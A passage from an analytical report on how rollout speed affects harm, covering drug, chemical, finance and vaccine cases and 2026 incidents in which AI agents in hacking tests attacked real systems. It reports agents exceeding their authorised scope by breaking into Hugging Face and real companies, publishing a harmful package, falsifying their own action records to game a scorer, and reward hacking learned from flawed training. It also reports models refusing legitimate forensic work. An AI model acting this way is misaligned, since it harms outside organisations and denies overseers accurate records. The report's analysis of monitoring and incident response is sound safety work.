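OpenAI stopped the test once it understood the alert, but finding every copy of the research model took longer. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, then found another little-used version and shut it down on 29 July.

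### Searching the logs with AI

Both companies had records of what the agents did, but far too many for people to read. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the timeline and list the credentials involved. The company says this took hours instead of days. The full account, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), still took until 27 July, two weeks after the attack ended.

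The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help with the investigation, because it meant submitting thousands of real attack commands and the models' safety rules could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, these models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The refusals probably did little harm because Hugging Face had already shut the agents out, but they would have slowed the response during an attack.

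AI was also good at finding stolen passwords and keys that a plain search missed. An ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of those the agents had taken. The rest were in the logs in coded form, so Hugging Face had the evidence of harm all along but couldn't read it.

OpenAI had monitoring software that could have raised the alarm earlier, but it was not running on these tests. The software reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and it already covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably a little generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with this incident in mind. An early warning is still believable, because the agents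 had written openly about hacking.

OpenAI also now tells responders to its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that time, the agents would take about 80 actions at the average pace of the July attack and about 160 at Saturday's pace. On 27 June the default was the opposite, and the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop.

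Monitoring of this kind depends on accurate records. In an outside investigation of the July test, Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents they studied had shown clear interest in altering the record of their own actions to fool the automatic scorer. About 7% of the records contained successful falsifications, all small, though this figure is rough because the investigators had only six days on site and saw only part of the material. OpenAI reviewed its models' training and wrote that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The difference in setting may explain the different findings. Nearly all of the agents' written reasoning about falsification concerned the scorer and not human reviewers, but investigators rely on the same records.

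### Anthropic's review of 141,006 tests

OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all hacking tests on the first day of the review and by the second had found three incidents, the earliest from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them.

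In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told it that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Entered a real company whose name matched the fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason |
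| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials from one of them to go further | An automatic check removed the package after about an hour |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Recognised that the company was real and stopped |

Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

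The package appeared on PyPI, a public library of Python code that programmers install. PyPI's own security system removed it, which ended new exposures, but an automatic filter can stop a harmful action without stopping its source. Nobody traced the package to a test of Claude, so Anthropic did not learn of the problem from the removal.

The six harmful runs were about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. Before July, Anthropic had usually checked only a sample of its test records after the event, and it has not said how large the sample was. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a random 10% sample about a 47% chance. The incidents went unnoticed for three months because nobody had looked, and Anthropic found them in about a day once it checked all the records.

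Searching every record also takes time. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the 141,006 runs, people would have about 1,410 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, that is 235 hours of work to find six real cases.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes a second search, in which automatic monitors read the records of recent internal tests of unreleased models. They found no model that had broken out of Anthropic's own isolated test environments. They did find that models had exploited environments that staff had set up wrongly, though without breaking into any outside system. Anthropic also built a monitor that runs during tests. If a model aggressively probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so staff no longer have to wait for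 a later search to find out.

### From operational failure to recklessness

In its first explanation, on 30 July, Anthropic judged the three incidents to be closer to a failure in how it had set up the tests than to an alignment failure (a fault in what the model is inclined to do). Claude had instructions to attack and a false assurance that nothing was real. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own.

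A month later, Anthropic still cited the operational failure but also identified two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets new evidence to preserve beliefs that suit its task. The other was recklessness, because the models took harmful actions on the real internet to solve a test.

Anthropic did not explain the change step by step, but a new case had made the first explanation harder to defend. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty setup could not explain those actions.

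The records of the earlier incidents also supported the new diagnosis. Before Mythos 5 published its package, it wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. It never reconsidered, even when real systems began to install the package. Opus 4.7 had less excuse, since it recognised in all four runs that its target was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

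Anthropic treats this diagnosis as preliminary. It has not settled how far the models knew the systems were real, and it is rerunning the tests with small changes to find out. The newest of the three models was the one that stopped. The three tests differed, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the comparison, though the result might mean newer models behave better.

One of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised and could be risky, then cited its goal as a reason to continue. Another paused because it thought the attack was wrong, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took the message for authorisation and went ahead.

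A minority of the agents refused to take part. Some left the message board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack soon joined in. Copies of one model evidently do not always make the same mistake, but these agents also persuaded one another, much as the programs in the flash crash reacted to each other's sales.

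OpenAI's agents are a less clear example of recklessness than Anthropic's, because some of them stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell from the agents' reasoning, the goal was still to fool the scorer. But in a log, an agent that gathers credentials to pass a test looks much like one that gathers them for their own sake, and the victim suffers the same loss either way.

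### Training tasks produced faster than anyone could check them

Both companies suspect that flaws in training contributed to this behaviour. They train their models partly on environments, which are tasks scored automatically. If an environment rewards cheating, or cannot be completed honestly, the model learns to cheat. OpenAI's agents left their first notes in May while trying to complete training tasks that depended on files they could not reach, and one of those tasks was impossible by mistake. OpenAI later found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

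Anthropic admitted that by the spring of 2026 it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Software flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and reviewers could not keep up. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use, for faults that ranged from rewarding cheating to not working at all, and returned them to use only after repair. Some faulty environments stayed in use longer because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

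These training errors matter more than a single bad test because every copy of the model inherits the habit. They are also harder to detect, since the flawed task may look ordinary and the resulting behaviour may appear only months later in a different setting. Latency was close to zero when agents broke into a server, but it could be long for the training error behind the break-in.

To test whether flawed training can make a model reckless, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training and several public Claude models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed training can produce recklessness, but weaker evidence that it caused the incidents of 2026, because the experiment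 concentrated bad examples that are much rarer in normal training.

### Test conditions and small losses

Anthropic's three July incidents and the attack on Hugging Face happened during tests in which models were told to hack. To measure what the models could do, the companies had left out safeguards that their public products have. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. These are the companies' own assessments, and the tests don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-event monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents, which could give a better idea of how often that happens.

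The losses were small compared with the access the agents gained. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of the company's code, but the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to relate to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets. The most serious loss Anthropic identified was several hundred rows of data from one company.

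The victims also had little reason to notice, because their losses were small. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the break-ins, and the agents had left the organisations' services running normally. The count of known incidents is therefore a minimum, and it depends on which companies search their records and publish what they find. Anthropic has urged other AI companies to do similar reviews.

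## What limited the damage in each case

The table compares the report's cases with the April 2021 pause of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine in the United States, a case in which the authorities reacted quickly.

| Case | Period of most exposures | Latency | Detection lag | Response lag | Source of the first signal | What stopped the harm | What people could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
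| Thalidomide, West Germany | 4 years | 8 months | 4 years | 11 days | Doctors who saw malformed babies | The maker withdrew it | Nothing |
| CFCs | 17 years (1970–87) | Decades | 44 years | 22 years | A calculation | A treaty | Nothing, though ozone slowly recovers |
| Mortgage securities | 3 years (2004–06) | Months, or years while house prices rose | 6 years | Months | Lenders' own executives | Investors stopped buying | Some losses, with public money |
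| Flash crash | 20 minutes | Seconds | 13 minutes, by a computer | Under a second | Falling prices | A five-second pause | The most extreme share trades |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Seconds | Minutes | Most of the 45 minutes | Emails that nobody read | Staff stopped the router | Positions, at a 7% loss |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes or less | Seconds | Under 78 minutes | Rest of the 78 minutes | Crashing computers | The company withdrew the rule | Almost every computer, within ten days |
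| ChatGPT update | 5 days | Hours to days | 3 days | 2 days | Testers' unease | A return to the older version | The model, but not users' decisions |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 5 days | Seconds | 9 days at OpenAI | 9 days for the last copy | Agents' notes, seen in May | Hugging Face shut the agents out | Stolen passwords, but not copied data |
| Anthropic's tests | 1 hour for the software package | Seconds | 3 months | None, as testing had already stopped | A search of old records | A package filter, or the end of the run | Access, but not the exposed data |
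| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | 6 weeks | 6 to 13 days | 6 weeks | 1 day | Doctors' reports to a national database | A government pause | Nothing, though doctors could treat patients |

### Did slowness help in the three slow disasters?

Thalidomide's slow rollout limited harm in Canada and other countries that started late, because they could use evidence from West Germany and Australia. Within West Germany, the slow rollout mostly delayed recognition of the cause. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* recounts that people looking for it also considered genetics, pollution and nuclear tests. Frances Kelsey prevented the most harm by keeping the drug off the American market.

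CFC production grew slowly enough for chemists to make the prediction that did most to limit the damage, though the slow growth was not itself a warning. The choice of chlorine over bromine was luck. Joe Farman, who reported the Antarctic ozone hole, thought the treaty was lucky too, writing in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the problem was in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

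Mortgage lending fits the claim worst because it was not slow, and public money did more than anything else to contain the losses.

Slow rollout therefore limited the damage substantially in one of the three disasters, and only across borders. It helped indirectly in the second and had no chance to help in the third. This evidence is much too weak to show that slowness is what usually protected people. A faster rollout could still have been worse in all three cases, and probably would have been for CFCs and mortgages.

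### Six clotting cases in 6.8 million doses

Defenders of fast rollout can reasonably argue that it exposes faults sooner, because a product that reaches millions of people within weeks also produces its first injuries within weeks. The vaccine case is the best evidence for this.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the COVID-19 vaccine from Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, on 27 February 2021, and the first people received it on 2 March. *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine* (Shimabukuro, 2021) describes six women, reported between 19 March and 12 April, who had a clot in the veins that drain the brain. The women were aged 18 to 48, and all had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. This combination was strange because low platelets normally cause bleeding.

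An expert group reviewed the six cases on 12 April (Lee, 2021, *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Technical (VaST) Subgroup Assessment*). The next day the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause (Schuchat and Marks, 2021, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*). The detection lag was 41 days and the response lag was one day.

Six cases in 6.86 million doses is a rate of fewer than one in a million, which sounds like nothing. To judge it, the CDC had to estimate how many cases would have occurred without the vaccine:

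1. Clots of this type affect roughly 0.5 to 2 people in 100,000 each year.
2. About 1.4 million doses had gone to women aged 20 to 50.
3. On average, each of those women had been at risk for half of the 41 days since vaccination began, or 5.6% of a year.
4. Multiplying these gives between 0.39 and 1.58 expected cases.

Six cases is about four times the highest of these estimates, and chance would produce six or more about once in 180 times. This evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming, because analysts chose the group after seeing who was ill.

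The low platelets made the evidence much stronger. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, a nationwide register study, found that before vaccination sinus thrombosis with low platelets occurred in only 0.18 per million people every 28 days, and less often in people under 55. At that rate there would have been about 0.2 cases among the 1.4 million women, so six was at least 30 times the expected number. The CDC could also compare the Janssen vaccine with the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Americans had received 182 million doses of those, with no reports of the combination. At the Janssen vaccine's rate there would have been about 160 cases.

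European cases had shown American doctors what pattern to look for, much as German births in 1961 had helped Canadians. By early April, European authorities had 222 reports of clots in the brain or abdomen among 34 million people who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar technology. *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination* points out that this number might still have been within the normal rate for such clots, but that the low platelets stood out.

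### The surveillance behind the pause

Rapid vaccination produced the cases, but three American monitoring systems had to detect the pattern in them. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes two of these systems. The first was a national database that accepted reports from doctors, manufacturers and the public. The law required health workers to report deaths and other serious events. By 21 April the database held 13,725 reports on this vaccine, 97% of them about minor reactions. The second was a text-message survey that followed about 339,000 recipients. It was good at counting fevers and headaches, but far too small to find a clot that struck one person in several hundred thousand.

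The third system searched medical records directly, without waiting for a doctor to suspect the vaccine, but it covered only about 113,000 Janssen doses and found no cases. At the rate that eventually emerged, that many doses would produce about half a case on average. Monitoring only this group, however carefully, would have missed the risk.

Testing before release had the same limit. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that one man in the large clinical trial had the combination of clots and low platelets, but a single case could not establish a pattern.

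### What the speed cost, and what it saved

The six known cases were a small part of the harm. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Oliver, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) reports that 39 people who received the vaccine before the pause developed clots with low platelets, including clots outside the brain, and that five of them died.

These figures can be used to estimate the effect of a slower rollout. About 8 million people received the vaccine before the pause, so the risk was about one in 205,000. At a steady 190,000 doses a day, the doses that led to six eventual cases would all have been given within a week. Symptoms, diagnosis, reporting and review took the other five weeks, while vaccination continued.

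| | Actual average pace | One-tenth of that pace |
|---|---|---|
| Doses per day | 190,000 | 19,000 |
| Time until the pause | 42 days | 100 days |
| Doses by then | 8.0 million | 1.9 million |
| Clotting cases | 39 | 9 |

The faster rollout led to a pause two months earlier and four times as many injuries. These numbers are rough because the real pace rose over the six weeks, but the direction follows from the exposure formula.

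The fast rollout was still right because the vaccine saved lives. Based on the model that MacNeil and colleagues report, each million doses would prevent about 60 to 150 COVID-19 deaths over six months. By day 42, the slow rollout would have reached 7.2 million fewer people. If none of them had found another vaccine, roughly 430 to 1,050 more people would have died of COVID-19, while 30 clotting cases, about four of them fatal, would have been avoided. Many would have found another vaccine, so the number of extra deaths would have been lower, but it would have had to be about a hundred times lower for the slow rollout to be the better choice. A slow rollout looks better for a flattering chatbot or an unneeded sedative than for a product that people urgently need.

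The pause also had a downside. In the surveys that MacNeil and colleagues cite, the share of adults willing to take this vaccine fell from 49% to 19% within a week. Polls gave conflicting results on whether the pause also made people more wary of other vaccines.

### When speed does reduce harm

A faster rollout can injure fewer people before anyone notices the harm when nobody knows who has used the product and observers see only totals, such as the number of patients with a given complaint each month.

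Suppose hospitals normally see 100 cases of a complaint a month, with a standard deviation of 10. A product starts to cause extra cases, and observers become suspicious when the accumulated excess reaches three standard deviations.

| | 60 extra cases a month | 6 extra cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the excess stands out | About a week | 25 months |
| Injuries by then | 15 | 150 |
| Total if symptoms appear 8 months after exposure | 495 | 198 |

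When symptoms are immediate, the fast product does a tenth as much harm as the slow one, because its cases arrive together while the slow product's cases are lost among background cases. When symptoms take eight months to appear, as with thalidomide, the slow product does less harm than the fast one. The two do equal harm at a latency of about two and a half months. Good records remove the fast product's advantage, because an investigator who knows who took the product can compare users with other people however fast it spreads.

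The argument that speed brings detection therefore holds only if latency is short and people are looking for harm. If the vaccine's clots had taken eight months to appear, about 45 million more people would have received it by then, and about 220 of them would have been injured. Thalidomide also lacked records, since companies gave doctors free samples. Vargesson notes that nobody will ever know how many women took the drug. Anthropic had short latency and complete records, but nobody searched the records for three months.

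AI agents can also act faster than the people monitoring them notice. Agents took control of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, and the company noticed after about two days. At a tenth of the speed, the agents would have needed more than five days, and the company might well have caught them before they took control, although slower activity might also have set off fewer alerts.

### Signals that nobody acted on

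In several cases, the harm continued although someone had the necessary information. Countrywide's executives had it, Knight had it in unread emails, and OpenAI's staff investigated an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

CFCs are the largest example. Factories made about 9 million tonnes of the two main gases in the thirteen years between the warning in 1974 and the treaty in 1987, compared with about 7 million tonnes in all the years before. These totals are interpolated from the industry's yearly production figures. Governments did take some action between the warning and the treaty. Besides the restrictions on spray cans, the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's* lists a voluntary European limit in 1979 and a United Nations group that began to draft a convention in 1981.

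Drug withdrawals show how common the delay is. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) compared the date of the first published report of a side effect with the date when any country first withdrew the drug. The median gap was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. Side effects were discovered sooner in later decades, but drugs with early reports were not withdrawn any sooner after those reports. In 39% of cases, only one country withdrew the drug.

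Part of that gap was sensible caution. A single report is rarely enough to justify a withdrawal, and Onakpoya and colleagues found each first report by starting from a drug already known to be harmful. Doctors at the time would have seen it among many reports that turned out to be false alarms. Three years is therefore an upper estimate of how long regulators typically hesitated after they could have known of the harm.

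The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contains fourteen histories of hazards, including asbestos, CFCs and radiation. According to its preface, a lack of political will to act seems to have mattered even more than a lack of trusted information.

By the exposure formula, hesitation does more damage when things move faster. Speed can also make people hesitate for longer, because a product that spreads quickly soon has many users who depend on it. OpenAI found this when it tried to move some conversations away from GPT-4o.

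However, sudden and visible harm creates urgency. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions on the same Sunday that it recognised the flattery, but took five months to improve the default model's handling of mental health crises. Millions of crashed computers were hard for CrowdStrike to ignore. Speed therefore probably shortens the response to obvious harm but lengthens it when the harm is gradual or disputed.

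Having a substitute also helps a great deal, as it did with CFCs in spray cans. American officials could pause one vaccine within a day partly because they had two others, as Lee's group noted. In April, when supplies were short, the CDC's advisers voted 10 to 4 to resume using the paused vaccine for all adults, with a warning. In December they advised people to prefer the other vaccines. The measured risk to women under 50 had barely changed, from 7 to 8 cases per million doses, but the other vaccines were now plentiful, and newer data showed that they also worked better. A company that keeps an older, tested version of an AI product ready to run has a similar substitute.

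### Trades and injuries

Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the flash crash, and CrowdStrike's customers could restore their computers, but nobody could restore a limb.

When people can undo the harm, the total damage depends on how long each victim waits for repair, so preparing for repair can help more than detecting the problem faster. When they cannot, each exposure before the stop adds to the permanent damage, and a faster rollout or a slower response means more people die or lose limbs. Delayed harms are the worst because they continue after the stop. The European Environment Agency calls these "pipelines" of unstoppable consequences, and expected thousands of Europeans to die of asbestos cancers over the following fifty years from dust they had already inhaled.

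Early warning can sometimes reduce committed harm by changing the treatment. The vaccine pause was meant partly to warn doctors that heparin, the usual drug for clots, might be dangerous for these patients. Four of the first six had received it. The warning was sensible, but there were too few patients to show whether it affected the death rate. Oliver and colleagues report that five of the 39 patients vaccinated before the pause died, as did three of the 15 vaccinated after it. They think the rapid progression of the worst clots explains why deaths did not become less frequent.

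AI incidents have caused both reversible and irreversible harm. Hugging Face could cancel stolen passwords within minutes, but it could not retrieve a copied file or know who would read it. A company that lets an agent act quickly therefore has reason to separate actions it can undo, such as editing a file that has a backup, from those it cannot, such as sending an email or publishing a package.

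### Disasters are remembered

All of these comparisons rely on cases that are famous mostly because something went badly wrong, which weakens them. Suppose 1,000 new products each have a hidden fault, and slow rollout exposes 950 of the faults while only a few people have used each product. The manufacturers fix or drop those products, and hardly anyone writes about them. A historian who studies only the other 50, which became disasters, will find that slow rollout failed every time, although it worked in 95% of cases.

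The same bias affects the fast cases. CrowdStrike had sent out about 40,000 updates before the one that became famous. Onakpoya and colleagues studied only drugs that some country withdrew, so their figures leave out drugs that regulators handled with a timely warning. The vaccine case has the opposite bias, because it became well known as an example of surveillance that worked.

The record also omits harms that nobody noticed, which biases it in favour of slow rollout. A product that slightly raises the rate of a common disease over thirty years may never be identified as a cause. Anthropic's three incidents would also be missing if the company had not searched its own records.

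A fair test would start from a list of products at launch, record how fast each spread, and follow all of them, including those that turned out well. Nobody appears to have done this across industries. Drug regulators come closest, since they know every drug they approved and when. Companies that run AI agents could do it for their own systems, because they have records of every release and run, including the ones that caused no trouble.

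## Whether the argument holds for AI more capable than human experts

One objection to applying the argument to advanced AI is that an AI able to cause a catastrophe would also be able to foresee it, and would act differently if it did not want the catastrophe. Accidents would then be a problem only until AI outperformed human experts, after which only bad goals would matter.

Great harm often takes only volume or access, so the objection is wrong to assume that it takes great ability. The old function that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital could do little except buy and sell shares. Ability is also uneven. The team that developed CFC-12 did not foresee its effect on ozone, and an AI might likewise be much better at designing a chemical than at predicting where it will end up. Foresight prevents harm only if it changes what the system does. Some agents in the 2026 hacking tests recognised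 that their targets were real, or that an attack was probably unauthorised, but carried on.

### What someone has to measure or wait for

Even a perfect reasoner needs evidence that somebody has collected. In the earlier disasters, better reasoning could have supplied part of the answer at the start, but the rest depended on measurements nobody had made or events that had not happened yet.

| Case | What good reasoning could have supplied | What someone had to measure or wait for |
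|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | A sedative for general sale needs a test on pregnant animals | How the pregnancies turned out, and which animals react as people do |
| CFCs | A gas that nothing removes from the lower air will reach the upper air | How fast chlorine destroys ozone, and what happens on polar clouds |
| Mortgage securities | Loans made without deposits will fail together if house prices fall | Whether and when prices would fall |
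| ChatGPT update | Training on users' approval rewards flattery | How months of flattery affect a vulnerable person |

A good experiment can shorten the wait. Rabbit pregnancies last about a month, so a test on rabbits could have revealed thalidomide's danger about eight times faster than human births did. But nobody knew beforehand that rabbits were a better choice than rats or mice.

In some systems, even much better information lets us predict only a little further ahead. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every two days, as they roughly do in weather. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately allows ten more doublings before the forecast fails, or only 20 days.

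In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology's social effects are also hard to predict from the technology alone, because they arise from complex interactions with people. The harm from sycophantic chatbots surprised most observers, while some widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulation of elections, had not appeared when they wrote.

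### How far prediction can replace waiting

Defenders of the objection can answer that people can predict some harms instead of waiting for them to appear, as Molina and Rowland did with ozone loss from CFCs. An AI that had read every paper might have made that prediction sooner, but only by about a year, because the chlorine cycle was new in 1973. It could have gained much more time by asking decades earlier where CFCs went and having someone measure them.

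A capable AI could recognise that nobody knew the outcome and hold the product back until someone had tested it, without needing to predict the outcome. Frances Kelsey did this with thalidomide.

This is the strongest version of the objection, and it weakens the argument, but prediction has limits. In 1984 scientists expected only a small ozone loss because their theory left out the reactions that mattered most over Antarctica, where the hole was already opening. Anyone relying on their estimate would have waited to act.

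Better prediction also changes which faults remain. Suppose 100 new products have hidden faults, of which 90 would show within a day and 10 would take a year. A good predictor catches 95% of the quick faults, because they resemble faults people have seen before, but only 20% of the slow ones. About 4 or 5 quick faults and 8 slow ones get through. The predictor has removed almost 90% of the faults, but slow faults now make up 64% of those that remain, up from 10%. The people in charge may also become less watchful, since the predictor is usually right.

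### Years of work in days

AI's speed is the best-supported part of the argument. Some of the clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof once someone formalizes it, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean that requires every step, even the obvious ones.

| Who did the work | What they formalized | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people | The Feit–Thompson theorem | 6 years |
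| A Tsinghua University team with AI | That theorem and three others | 7 months |
| Dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents, with occasional human directions | Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days |
| Dozens of agents, directed by staff at the company Axiom Math | The classification of finite simple groups | 24 days |

The first two rows come from Han (2026), *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code*, a Chinese newspaper report of 3 September. Zhou Yuan, a member of the Tsinghua team, said then that a complete check of the classification was still very far off. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete check less than eight weeks later. The classification lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, the structures that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages.

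Mathematicians had also expected formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that one of them held a five-year grant for it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* puts the finished proof at 13 million lines. Axiom's proof has 43.1 million lines, which would take a person about six years to read at one line a second for eight hours every working day.

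Nobody has to read the proofs, because Lean checks each step and catches errors almost immediately. These proofs are therefore better evidence that AI can work fast than that it can do harm fast. The same speed also helped Axiom find mistakes that human experts had left in the published arguments, including 34 noteworthy problems and many minor ones.

AI does less well without such a checker. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

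Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded on a platform that gave them a shared map of which theorems depended on which. Better tools can therefore make agents much faster even when there is no new model for outsiders to evaluate.

The number of agents is growing too. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and it expects this growth to slow. Use may grow at a different rate from capacity, but if agents' actions grew 4.6-fold a year, errors per action would have to fall by 78% a year to keep the number of errors constant.

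Copying also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model each do the same task every day and get it wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 100 copies fail each day. If the errors come from a flaw that all the copies share, as the credit ratings of 2006 shared one assumption about house prices, all 10,000 fail on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average is the same, but a payment system that can cope with 100 failures in a day may collapse under 10,000. The days without failures also give its operators false confidence.

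### Google DeepMind's view of mistakes

Researchers at Google DeepMind are less worried about mistakes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate mistakes from deliberate misuse and from misalignment, in which an AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm the AI did not know it would cause. In their example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

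They are concerned with severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity, and think mistakes are much less likely to cause it than misuse or misalignment. Since a mistake has no adversary behind it, standard safety engineering should work as well for AI as it does for people. They believe it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they acknowledge that this is partly because severe harm is such a high bar. They leave mistakes out of their plan but suggest four precautions:

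- making AI more capable
- keeping it away from situations with extreme stakes
- using automatic shields to check its actions
- releasing it in stages

Their definition favours their conclusion. Few settings allow a short sequence of actions to do enormous damage, and people tend to guard those settings closely. But the three slow disasters built up over years of sales and lending. If one model gave the same subtly harmful advice to hundreds of millions of people, the harm would build up the same way. Some such cases would count as misalignment, because Shah and colleagues' definition of knowledge includes an "instinctive" bias learned in training. A long series of honest errors seems to fall outside their areas, though they do not present those areas as exhaustive.

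A large number of actions does not by itself refute their view. Suppose AI agents take a billion actions a day, one in a million goes wrong, and each error costs $1,000. The loss is $365 million a year, less than Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes, and insurers could probably absorb it. The harm can be much larger if the errors are serious, shared and slow to appear. Suppose a product reaches two million new people a day and gives one in 1,000 a lasting injury that appears after 240 days. By the time the first injury appeared, 480 million people would have used the product and about 480,000 of them would be injured or certain to be, roughly forty times the usual estimates of thalidomide's toll.

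Some of the good record that Shah and colleagues credit to safety engineering came from luck, such as the choice of chlorine rather than bromine for refrigerants.

Shah and colleagues also write that if AI begins to automate AI research, there may be "very little calendar time in which to notice and react" to problems. They rely instead on capabilities improving without large jumps as computing power and research effort increase, so that developers can test their safety methods at each step. This would work well for faults that show up in a test. But the steps could be only weeks apart, in which case a harm that takes nine months to appear would be noticed several generations of AI too late.

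### Institutions that slow AI down

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will spread slowly however capable it becomes. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), their essay, predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades. They see limits on how fast methods are invented, how fast companies build products with them, and how fast people adopt those products. They expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which failed in hospitals.

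In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues still argued that human and organisational change would limit the pace of rollout more than the technology would, although they expected capabilities to keep improving quickly. If they are right, faster AI need not mean faster exposure, because hospitals, regulators and cautious managers would keep the rollout slow.

In medicine, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years. Trials might become faster if, for instance, drugs could be tested in computer simulations, and useful drugs would then reach patients sooner. But part of a trial's length is the time patients' bodies take to react. A simulation can replace that wait only if it includes the mechanism that causes a drug's harm, and its makers may not know that mechanism yet.

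Several things could weaken these limits without anyone deciding to remove them. One is that some products need no institution's permission. ChatGPT reached hundreds of millions of users in less than two and a half years without a regulator having to approve each new version.

Updates are probably the largest gap in the protection that careful adoption gives, because an organisation can take years to choose a product and then accept every change to it automatically. Airlines and hospitals adopt technology carefully, but CrowdStrike's faulty rule still reached them overnight. A hospital could likewise test an AI system thoroughly and receive a different model from its supplier the next morning.

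Urgency also speeds up adoption. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine came into wide use quickly because people were dying of COVID-19, and a war could create similar pressure to use AI. Competition can have the same effect if firms that wait lose customers to firms already using AI.

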